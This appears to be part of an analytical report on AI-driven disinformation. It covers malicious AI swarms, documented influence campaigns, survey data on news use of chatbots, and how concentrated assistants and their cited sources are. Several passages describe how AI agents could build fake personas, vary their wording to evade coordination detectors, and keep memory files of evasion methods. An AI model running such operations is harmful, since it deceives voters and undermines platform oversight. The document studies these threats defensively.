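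### How a network of accounts imitates agreement

AI-run accounts could behave differently enough from one another to pass for strangers who happen to agree, whereas a thousand identical posts look like spam. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call a network of such accounts a malicious AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

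Suppose an operator wants voters to think that hardly anyone objects to a pension bill. The agents would map who talks to whom online and pick out communities, such as nurses, football supporters and retired miners. One or more would join each community as a plausible member and chat about shifts or matches for weeks. Then they would start mentioning, each in its own style, that the bill seems fair enough, and liking one another's posts. A nurse who saw this opinion in all three communities would count it as several independent judgements, though one operator had produced them all.

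Schroeder and colleagues call the result a "synthetic consensus". They argue that people are swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence, and that some will then repeat the opinion. The varied wording also helps hide the network, because detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence.

This method suits some falsehoods better than others. Parliament publishes the results of votes, so anyone can refute a crowd of strangers who insist that a bill passed when it didn't. Only a good poll can show what nurses think of the bill, so a false impression of their opinion is harder to correct.

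The article by Schroeder and colleagues is a policy paper in the journal *Science* and reports no new experiment. The evidence it cites is mostly about the components of a swarm, such as language models that have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings and deepfakes that appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Schroeder and colleagues forecast the swarm's effect on democracy, and they describe the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, the components are already emerging, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

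Anthropic disrupted an operation that had some features of a swarm and linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators shared an AI agent whose long-term memory files listed approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. But a human committee reviewed the content, so the operation was far from autonomous.

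Schroeder and colleagues' main example from before generative AI is the network of Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human operators in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the cost and slow pace of human labour held such campaigns back, and that AI can remove those limits. If they are right, later campaigns should do better, but more posts will help much less if the real obstacle was that few people were paying attention.

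### Large output, small audiences

In most of the campaigns that companies and researchers documented in 2025 and 2026, the obstacle seems to have been getting people's attention. Investigators often grade such campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles, but most of the content drew little observable engagement from real people. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two. On September 11, 2025, the sites showed signs of coordination by publishing almost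 identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. They also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to one operator.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which would have cost roughly €110 at the 2022 prices. Anthropic, whose internal detection systems found the operation, rated it Category Two as well, with no evidence that it had reached authentic communities.

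OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that also attracted little interest. In one, operators posing as Americans had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They also asked it to polish their internal work reports, which gave OpenAI a description of their methods. OpenAI put the activity in Category One because most of the posts drew little or no observable engagement.

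View counts can overstate the size of an audience. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China in AI-generated voiceovers, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Yet some of its videos had no comments, and fake accounts probably wrote the comments on others, according to *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis company Graphika. Before the 2026 US midterms, Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about Democratic candidates, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026).

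Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations and concluded that AI had increased their speed and scale, but that the content was still low quality and its reach among real people still limited. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a far more sophisticated system that profiles users and tailors messages to them, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of such a campaign.

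*Pundit by Prompt*, a later Graphika report (Sadek and Turner, 2026), is less reassuring. Sadek and Turner found more than 300 accounts and channels with AI-made commentators or deepfakes of real ones. These attracted viewers, some of whom wrote in with questions. Pro-China and anti-Western themes recurred, though much of the commentary was factual. Sadek and Turner couldn't identify the operators or confirm that they were working together, and some may only have wanted advertising money. An invented pundit can evidently build a following, but attracting viewers to commentary on gold prices and world affairs falls far short of making a population believe something false about a vote.

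The documented campaigns probably make open platforms look safer than they are. AI companies can catch an operation while its authors are still writing, and Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. Operators who run downloadable models on their own computers avoid this scrutiny, and the most successful campaigns may be ones nobody caught. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a reader can believe a post without liking or sharing it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

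### The two routes side by side

Low cost favours open platforms, while reach favours assistants.

| | Open platforms | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Low: about $0.10 to verify an X account, plus the cost of running it | High for an outsider, who must first gain control of a company or supplier; low for an owner |
| Reach per attempt | Usually very small, unless real people or a large outlet pass the message on | Potentially every user who asks about the subject |
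| Visibility to opponents | High for a public post, low for the link between the accounts behind it | Low, though an opponent can put the same question to the assistant |
| Speed of rebuttal | Possibly minutes for one post; weeks or months to expose a network | Slow while nobody notices; possibly hours once a journalist does |
| Who answers for it | An operator who may be hard to identify, or a contractor with an unknown client | A known company, if someone can prove intent |

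Which route is easier depends on who wants to deceive people. A foreign intelligence service or a campaign consultant can start posting on X immediately but has no obvious way into the company behind a large assistant, whereas that company's owner already has access. The third position is therefore strongest for outsiders, who are behind most of the documented campaigns. How far an owner's greater reach outweighs an outsider's many easy attempts depends on how many people see each deception, how many believe it, and how likely it is to be discovered.

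Speed of rebuttal is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on who is looking. Most of the fake accounts in LKM's network were created in June and July 2025, so they had been running for a couple of months before the near-identical articles appeared. Exposure may also take longer where officials share less information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry weakened before the 2026 midterms.

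Finding the operator doesn't always reveal who paid. Anthropic named LKM Company but couldn't confirm which customers had commissioned its articles about Congo.

### What opponents gain from openness

People who fear assistants more reply that openness also helps the other side, because an opposition economist can correct a false post directly underneath it. It also helps investigators, who could compare the text and publication times of LKM's articles without access to anyone's private conversations.

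Anthropic's findings further support this reply. The operations with the widest authentic reach had state media to carry their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily content for the station Radio Lengo Songo. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four, two levels above LKM's 70 websites. A popular assistant resembles a radio station more than a network of fake accounts, because both already have an audience, and that audience can't see other people's replies.

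An assistant may also seem more credible than an anonymous account. In 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Brandt argues that chatbots can give such claims a credibility "no social media post could match". Nobody had to control either company for this to happen, so a campaign that begins on an open platform can sometimes gain credibility from an assistant.

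However, the chance to answer in public helps less than it first appears. Schroeder and colleagues explain that honest networks can't simply match malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear over measured messages, and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fake accounts, since these inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. And opponents can't correct a message in a private group they haven't joined.

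Some operators may even welcome exposure. Once people know that many accounts are fake, they may start to suspect real ones, including the economist who corrects the post about the pension vote. That would suit an operator who wanted only to spread distrust, but not one who needed most voters to believe that the bill had passed, because people who doubt everything they read online would doubt the fake accounts too.

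## How many people get news from AI assistants, and how far they rely on them

Someone who took over an assistant could mislead only the people who read its answers, so all three positions depend on the size of that audience. Surveys describe the audience in four ways that are easy to confuse. Reach is the share of people who see an assistant's account of the news in a given period, such as a week. Frequency is how often they see one. Reliance is how far they depend on the assistant for a fact, which is greatest when they hear the fact nowhere else. A journalist who asks ChatGPT about every big story but checks each answer against three newspapers counts toward its reach but hardly relies on it. Trust is whether people believe what they read.

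### People who go to a chatbot for news

Most of the numbers in this section come from three 2026 surveys. The largest is the Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. Its researchers questioned nearly 100,000 people online in 48 markets in January and February (Tobitt, *Publishing trends for 2026*, 2026). One chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), covers standalone assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which people have to open on purpose.

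For *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, Britain and the United States, between 14 August and 28 September. They also asked about AI that people come across inside other services. The Pew Research Center questioned 5,166 US adults between 24 and 30 August. Haner (2026) reports the answers on chatbots in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, and Eddy (2026) reports those on search in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*.

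| Survey | What people said they did | 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital News Report, 48 markets | Used an AI chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | 7% in 2025 |
| Generative AI and News Report, six countries tracked since 2024 | Used generative AI for news in the past week | 9% | 6% in 2025, 3% in 2024 |
| Generative AI and News Report | Used generative AI to get information in the past week | 38% | 24% in 2025, 11% in 2024 |
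| Generative AI and News Report | Saw AI answers or summaries in search in the past week | 57% | |
| Pew, United States | Get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 9% in 2025 |
| Pew, United States | Come across AI summaries in search at least sometimes | 77% | 65% in 2025 |

Only a minority of people get news from chatbots so far. Just 1% of respondents to the Digital News Report called AI their main source of news, and 1% of Pew's respondents called chatbots their preferred way of getting it. Most Americans who get news from chatbots do so rarely. In Haner's figures, 3% of adults get news from them often, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely, while 65% never do.

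Weekly use for news varies widely between countries around the global average of 10%. Tobitt reports that it was 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece, but 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. The Reuters Institute found faster growth in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. A false answer from a popular chatbot would therefore reach a much larger share of South Koreans than of Britons.

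Among people aged 18 to 24, 17% used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% in the oldest group. Use rose most since 2025 among those aged 25 to 34, by four percentage points.

Users are also unusually interested in the news and, to a lesser degree, unusually political. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use was 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. It was 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right. This fits the sceptics' view that users hear the news elsewhere too. Friends may also ask these users about politics, which could spread a chatbot's falsehoods to people who don't use it, but none of the three surveys tested that.

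Surveys that ask about "news" probably miss much of the politically important use of AI assistants. A nurse who asks an assistant what the invented pension bill would do to her retirement might tell a pollster that she was looking for advice. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in the six countries tracked since 2024, 24% of people had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% for advice and 18% to answer factual questions. Nobody has counted how many of these questions were about public affairs. If a quarter of the people who use AI for information ask it about matters that a government might want to misrepresent, that group is as large as the whole audience for "news".

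### Why American use looks flat in one survey and rising in another

The Digital News Report found that 6% of Americans used chatbots for news each week in both 2025 and 2026. Pew found that the share who use them for news at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%. The two surveys asked different questions on different dates, so both results can be right.

The Reuters Institute asked about use in the past week, while Pew asked people to choose between "often", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never" without defining those words. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the news once a month might well answer "sometimes" to Pew, but would usually not be counted in the Reuters Institute's weekly figure. Pew's figure rose by six points, five from people who said "sometimes" and one from people who said "often", so occasional use seems to have spread faster than weekly use.

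The surveys also cover different periods. The Digital News Report compares one winter with the next, while Pew compares August 2025 with August 2026, so only Pew's figures could include growth after February 2026. Simon and his colleagues surveyed people at about the same time as Pew and also found a rise, though their figure combines six countries. Sample size may explain a small part of the difference. The Digital News Report has roughly 2,000 respondents per market, so chance alone could hide a rise of about a point in any one country, but it is very unlikely to have produced a six-point rise in Pew's larger samples.

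The 10% in the Digital News Report and the 9% in the Generative AI and News Report are close partly by coincidence, because they are averages for different sets of countries, about seven months apart.

### Summaries that people meet while searching

Far more people see AI-written answers without opening an assistant. Simon calls this "incidental" exposure, because people come across the AI in a service they were using for another purpose. Search engines are the largest source, and more than half of respondents had seen an AI answer there in the past week. About 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news article, but the news organisation has usually chosen to display that summary next to its own report.

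In Pew's survey, 59% of American adults said they see search summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. Eddy points out that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both. According to Pew's age breakdown, reported in the newsletter Plainspoke (2026), 76% of adults under 30 see them often, compared with 33% of those 65 and over. Older people seldom use chatbots for news, so they are much more likely to see an AI answer in search results than in a chatbot.

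When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60% said they do, 30% said they don't and 10% weren't sure (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026).

Weekly reach can also be high when most searches produce no summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed the browsing records of a panel of users, found an AI Overview on about 18% of Google searches in data from early 2025. If each search had an independent 18% chance of producing one, a person who searched five times in a week would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. That person would count towards reach after a single summary, even if it had nothing to do with news.

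*How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Wang and Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true, though few prefer search to other ways of getting news. Someone who sees a post falsely claiming that the pension bill passed might therefore search for the result and find an AI summary. An accurate summary would correct the claim, but if the summary had been manipulated to support it, the reader would wrongly think they had verified it.

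Google currently limits this danger for headline news. The Reuters Institute found that Google turns AI Overviews off for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to journalists' reports instead. A search for "pension vote result" on the evening of the vote would probably bring up newspaper headlines, while "what does the pension bill change" would be more likely to bring up an AI summary. The weekly figure of 57% therefore overstates how many people would see an AI account of the vote itself. But the restriction is Google's policy, so someone who controlled the search engine could remove it.

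Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that in a Pew poll from December 2025, only 1% of Americans said they turn first to AI chatbots for breaking news. People who hear a story on television or read it in a newspaper may later ask an assistant to explain it, but by then they already know that something happened.

### How often users open the sources

A reader who opens the article behind an AI assistant's answer can catch a false statement but will rarely catch an omission. The same survey produced two very different figures, which makes it easy to misread how often people open these articles.

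Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a share of all respondents, including the roughly nine in ten who don't use chatbots for news. Among the 9% who do, the share is about 42%, as Tobitt reports, which is consistent with 4% of all respondents. The Decoder's summary of the survey put "only 4 percent" who click through beside the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news, which could easily mislead readers into thinking that users believe the answers and almost never check them.

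The same difficulty affects comparisons with older services. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of all respondents regularly click through from search and 17% from social media, but many more people use those services for news, so the gap with chatbots doesn't show that chatbot users are less careful. Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say that they click to verify a story or learn about its source. The share of users who regularly click through also varies by country, from 56% in South Korea to 26% in Denmark.

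The Reuters Institute warns that people don't always remember what they clicked, and that some will claim to be more diligent than they are. Browsing records, which are available for search summaries, suggest much less checking than people report. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* analysed such records and found that users very rarely clicked on the sources cited inside an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an Overview. This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions, on which people would have clicked less anyway.

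Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to avoid that problem. They recruited 1,065 people who use Chrome on a computer, according to the trade site PPC Land, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google Search unchanged for some users, chosen at random, and removed AI Overviews from the page for the others. Because chance decided who saw the summaries, the two groups should otherwise have behaved alike.

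When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches with no clicks rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches stayed about the same. PPC Land also reports that the summaries did not improve users' search experience. In the observational records, the share of visits with a click was about 47% lower on pages with an Overview. The 39.8% fall is fairly close to that gap, so easy questions probably explain only a small part of it.

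The experiment covered all kinds of searches, and its volunteers were willing to let researchers watch their browsing, so the effect on news searches by the general public could be larger or smaller. One analysis that the UCLA Anderson Review cites found that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. But that figure includes searches with no AI summary, and most searches ended without such a click even before the summaries became common. The experiment is better evidence of the summaries' own effect, which is to prevent about two in five of the visits to outside websites that searchers would otherwise make.

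These results don't prove that the 42% of chatbot users who report clicking through are exaggerating. The survey asked keen news readers about their chatbot habits, while the experiment recorded all kinds of searches by its volunteers. A person can also "often" open the source of an important story and still click a source in few of the hundreds of answers they see in a month. To test the survey answers, researchers would need browsing records from people who use chatbots for news.

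### Trust, and why people use assistants anyway

Published figures for trust in AI news range from 6% to 72%, mainly because they describe different people. In the Digital News Report, 20% of the public trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. The share who trusted chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Tobitt reports that only 6% of people in Britain trusted the chatbots' answers.

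The Reuters Institute's chapter doesn't specify whether these "users" are people who use chatbots for any purpose or only those who use them for news, but the 44% probably describes people who use them for news. For 44% of users and 17% of non-users to average 20%, users must make up about 11% of the sample. That is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news each week and far below the share who use them for any purpose.

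In the Generative AI and News Report, Simon reports a much higher figure, 72%, for people who had used AI for news. If the arithmetic is right, both surveys questioned roughly the same kind of user, so something else must explain the gap. The 72% concerns answers people had received themselves, whereas the 44% concerns news from chatbots in general, and people may think better of answers they sought out. The countries and months also differed. Neither figure measures whether the answers were trustworthy.

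Trust and use are more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests this is because people open a chatbot deliberately but often come across news on social networks by accident. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, but using chatbots may also lead people to trust them.

More people use AI for speed and ease than for reliability. In the Generative AI and News Report, 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 56% chose being able to ask in ordinary language. Only 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than elsewhere.

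People who value an assistant for its speed may tolerate many errors, which weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that a company caught lying would lose its users. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. They haven't all stopped using chatbots for news, though the figure wouldn't include people who quit because of errors. A deliberate lie might anger users more than a mistake, but they would first have to recognise it as a lie. According to Plainspoke's account of the same survey, 29% of chatbot news users find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure. Still, people who chose an assistant for convenience have little reason to stay with it if a rival is just as fast.

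Plainspoke reports that 58% of Americans who have seen search summaries have at least some trust in the information in them, up from 53% a year earlier. Because summaries reach many more people than chatbots do, even this moderate trust could matter more than trust in chatbots to someone trying to deceive a population.

### How many people have no other source

The argument that a few assistants could control what people see depends more on reliance than on reach, frequency or trust. Reach only limits how large the audience could be, frequency determines how many people would see a short-lived lie, and trust determines whether they would believe it at first.

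None of the three surveys asked directly how many people would have nowhere else to learn a particular fact, but the closest figures available are low. AI is the main news source for 1% of people. In the Digital News Report, about a quarter of chatbot users said they use chatbots because they go there first for most things, which would be two or three in every hundred people. Tobitt reports that 12% of people now get their news only from platforms, up from 6%. If chatbot users were as likely as anyone else to be in that group, about one person in a hundred would use a chatbot for news each week without also watching television news or visiting a news site. Even those people would probably see newspapers' reports on social media.

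The earlier example of the invented pension vote assumed that 30 of every 100 voters would ask a controlled assistant about it. The Digital News Report suggests that in Britain about four in 100 people use any chatbot for news in a given week, and that one of those four regularly opens the original source. If someone controlled every chatbot and the other three heard nothing else about the vote, the false result would mislead three voters in 100. That is enough to tip a very close election but far short of a majority. The real figure would be lower, because people who use chatbots for news follow the news closely and not all of them would ask about the vote.

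*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. Those who asked only about a candidate's record could still have learned the election results from television.

People probably rely on AI assistants more for details, such as the pension amendment that few outlets would explain, than for headlines. The most common use of chatbots for news is asking a follow-up question about a story the person has already heard. The share of people who might ask about a detail is also closer to the 38% who use AI for information than to the 9% who say they use it for news. People who use several assistants could compare answers, but only if they thought the question was worth asking more than once.

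Weekly use of AI assistants for news in the six countries has risen by three percentage points a year since 2024. At that rate, it would pass 20% in 2030. Reliance could rise faster or more slowly than use. It would rise faster if people gave up other sources as they took up assistants. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use both search engines and news less, with the larger drop in search. A survey could measure reliance directly by asking people, the day after a parliamentary vote, whether they knew the result, where they first learned it and whether they had seen it anywhere else.

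## How concentrated the assistants are, and the news sources they cite

The estimate that a false report of the pension vote might mislead three in 100 British voters assumed that someone controlled every chatbot. The owner of one assistant would reach only its users, so the owner's power depends on how people divide their use among assistants. The assistants also depend on the news outlets they read. If they favour a few outlets, an error or a lie from one newsroom could appear in a large share of answers.

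The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can measure both kinds of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so ten companies with 10% each give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large companies count for more. A company with half the market adds 2,500 to the index, while ten companies that split the other half equally add only 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the "effective number" of companies, which is how many equal-sized companies would produce the same index. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, Nielsen uses 2,000 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

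### Counting users, visits or sessions

The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4% of AI assistant users worldwide, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). The squares of these shares add 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Even if one company held the remaining 15.6%, the total would rise only to about 3,270.

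Graphite, a marketing agency, counts sessions instead of users. A session is one visit to an assistant's website or one period of using its app. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had about 81% of sessions across six services in September 2026 (61.35 billion of 76 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT alone therefore adds about 6,560 to the index. None of the other five services reached 10%, so together they could add at most about 180.

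Website visits, excluding app use, give a result between these two. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports estimates of these visits from Similarweb, another analytics company.

| What the estimate counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI, at least | Effective number of assistants, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users, May 2026 (Hale) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,030 | 3.3 |
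| Website visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,950 | 2.5 |
| App and website sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 6,560 | 1.5 |

All three results are well above 2,000, but an effective number of three companies is very different from one and a half. Much of the gap is because people use ChatGPT more heavily than its rivals. Huang's Sensor Tower post, *State of AI 2026* (2026), puts average use at about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports 1.1 billion, 245 million and 662 million users, respectively. On these figures, ChatGPT has 55% of the three assistants' users but about 71% of the time people spend on them.

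Apps explain part of the difference between visits and sessions. An earlier Graphite report, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, found that 83% of AI use takes place in mobile apps, so a count of website visits misses it. Graphite could not check the app data independently. Its chief executive, who wrote the report, discloses a financial interest in showing that AI is large and growing, though that interest is more relevant to the estimate of total AI use than to ChatGPT's share.

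Whether sessions or users are the better measure of control depends on how long a deception lasts. If ChatGPT's operator misreported the pension vote for one evening, the lie would reach people who opened ChatGPT that evening. The number of sessions is a better guide to how many people that is, because someone who uses ChatGPT daily and Gemini once a month would probably ask ChatGPT. If the lie lasted a month, most of ChatGPT's users, including occasional ones, could come across it, so the number of users would matter more.

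User shares probably understate how many people one company can reach. The calculation normally divides each assistant's users by the sum for all assistants, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. If assistant users had 1.5 assistants on average, ChatGPT's 46.4% share would mean that about 70% of them used ChatGPT. Some of those ChatGPT users would also use another assistant that could contradict it.

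The number of companies a government would have to pressure also depends on the measure used. Graphite estimates that one company handles about four-fifths of sessions, while Sensor Tower estimates that three companies together account for about the same share of users.

None of these measures counts news questions separately. In OpenAI's sample of about a million ChatGPT messages, which Graphite uses, about 52% asked for information or advice, and many of the rest were tasks such as rewriting an email. Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the updated report with the 76-billion figure no longer compares AI used for search with search engines, because it can't do so reliably.

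One estimate gives ChatGPT a much smaller lead at news sites. *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (locaihost_data, 2026), a blog post that uses Similarweb data, reports that ChatGPT sends 39.6% of the visitors that news sites get from AI chatbots, compared with 83.5% at a typical university site. This counts only people who click a link, so it favours assistants whose users click more. This weak evidence suggests that ChatGPT's share of all sessions may overstate its share of news questions.

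The figures for assistants also leave out AI search summaries. Google is a distant second in the chatbot market, but it probably shows AI-written answers to more people than any other company does, because its AI Overviews have over twice as many monthly users as ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's lead has shrunk on every measure. The analytics company Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose to 25.2% and Grok's to 15.2% (Fortune, 2026). The HHI for those three apps fell from about 5,000 to about 2,900. Graphite's estimate of ChatGPT's share of sessions fell from 89% in late 2025, when Graphite counted five services, to 81%. By September 2026, Meta AI had narrowly passed Gemini in daily app users in the United States, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Someone who wanted to deceive the public through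 assistants would now have to control more of them than in early 2025 to reach the same proportion of users.

### Where assistants send people who click

A small number of assistants send readers to many websites. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied 8,082 news and media sites, using monthly estimates of the visitors each received from search engines and from five assistants. In 2025 the HHI, a measure of concentration, was 57 for visits from ordinary search. For the assistants it ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity. Visits from search were as concentrated as if 175 sites had shared them equally, compared with 60 sites for Grok and 21 for Perplexity.

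The sites that assistants favoured were also more reliable on average than those search favoured. Media Bias/Fact Check scores outlets' factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Zhou and colleagues averaged these scores, giving more weight to sites with more visitors. Search scored 2.50 and the assistants scored between 1.68 and 2.18, which is 13 to 33% lower.

Some of that improvement may come from a different mix of publications. Academic journals received 10 to 16% of the visits from assistants but only 1.7% of those from search. Newspapers received 6 to 13% from assistants and 23.6% from search. A medical journal may be an excellent source on vaccines, but it doesn't cover daily news such as parliamentary votes.

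This method is limited because it counts only clicks. It shows which outlets gain visitors, but most people who read an AI answer never open a source.

### What happens when good publishers block AI crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may not collect. By December 2025, 3,224 of the sites that Zhou and colleagues studied had blocked at least one of the five assistants at some point. Of these, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT's crawlers, but only 271 had blocked Grok's. Depending on the assistant, between 85% and 97% of the sites that blocked it had high ratings for factual reporting, and newspapers were heavily over-represented among them.

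These decisions left ChatGPT and Perplexity with a pool of sites that was more concentrated, less reliable and further to the right. Gemini's pool also became more concentrated, but its reliability barely changed.

Zhou and colleagues used Perplexity, which had the longest record, to trace where readers went when sites blocked its crawler. They compared these sites, before and after blocking, with sites that had not blocked it. Blocking cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46 to 48%, and those visits went mainly to other sites of similar size. When the share of similar-sized sites that blocked the crawler rose by ten percentage points, a site's visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% when the blocking sites had similar factual ratings and 4% when they had similar politics. Because large publishers block most often, the largest ones that still allow the crawler collect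 most of the displaced readers.

Perplexity's HHI rose from about 260 when it entered the data to about 590 at the end of 2025. The pool of available sites became only slightly more concentrated over that time, so most of the rise must come from how Perplexity selects sites or which links its users click. The sites that readers reached became only a little less reliable, which suggests that Perplexity partly made up for losing good publishers by relying more on those that remained.

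Blocking an assistant protects a publisher's work, but it can also make deception easier. If several careful newspapers do this, the assistant has fewer independent accounts of the pension vote that could contradict a false one.

### British questions and national news markets

An assistant's citations show which outlets it displays, even when nobody opens the links. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 randomly generated news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google and analysed more than 2,500 links. The Guardian was a source in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet. Google cited it in 52.5% of its AI Overviews, and Perplexity in 36% of its answers.

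IPPR attributes some of these differences to business arrangements. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with an AI company, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies away from its content. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, notes that Perplexity cites the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. A reader's choice of assistant can determine whether an answer draws on BBC reporting, even if nobody intends to mislead.

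On average, each tool's most-cited news brand received 34% of its citations of journalism. A 34% share alone adds 1,156 to the HHI. Nielsen calculated the index for each of the four tools from the shares of its ten most-cited brands. He compared the results with 2017 British data on television, printed newspapers, and online news reached directly or through search, aggregators and social media. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

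Nielsen warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people read, while IPPR's come from test questions. A hundred questions can also cluster on subjects that a few outlets cover well. British news habits have also changed in the nine years between the two sets of data.

Nielsen's picture of heavy concentration doesn't necessarily conflict with the HHI of 166 to 475 that Zhou and colleagues found. They counted visits to thousands of sites on all kinds of subjects, while IPPR counted citations in answers about British news. A single country has few large news organisations, so the HHI for its news will be higher whatever service people use.

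Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets and calculated how each country's online news traffic was divided among them. The concentration index for Britain was 1,877, mainly because the BBC had 40% of the traffic. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median was 1,715, equivalent to about six owners with equal shares. Online news was therefore already fairly concentrated, before counting any effect of AI assistants.

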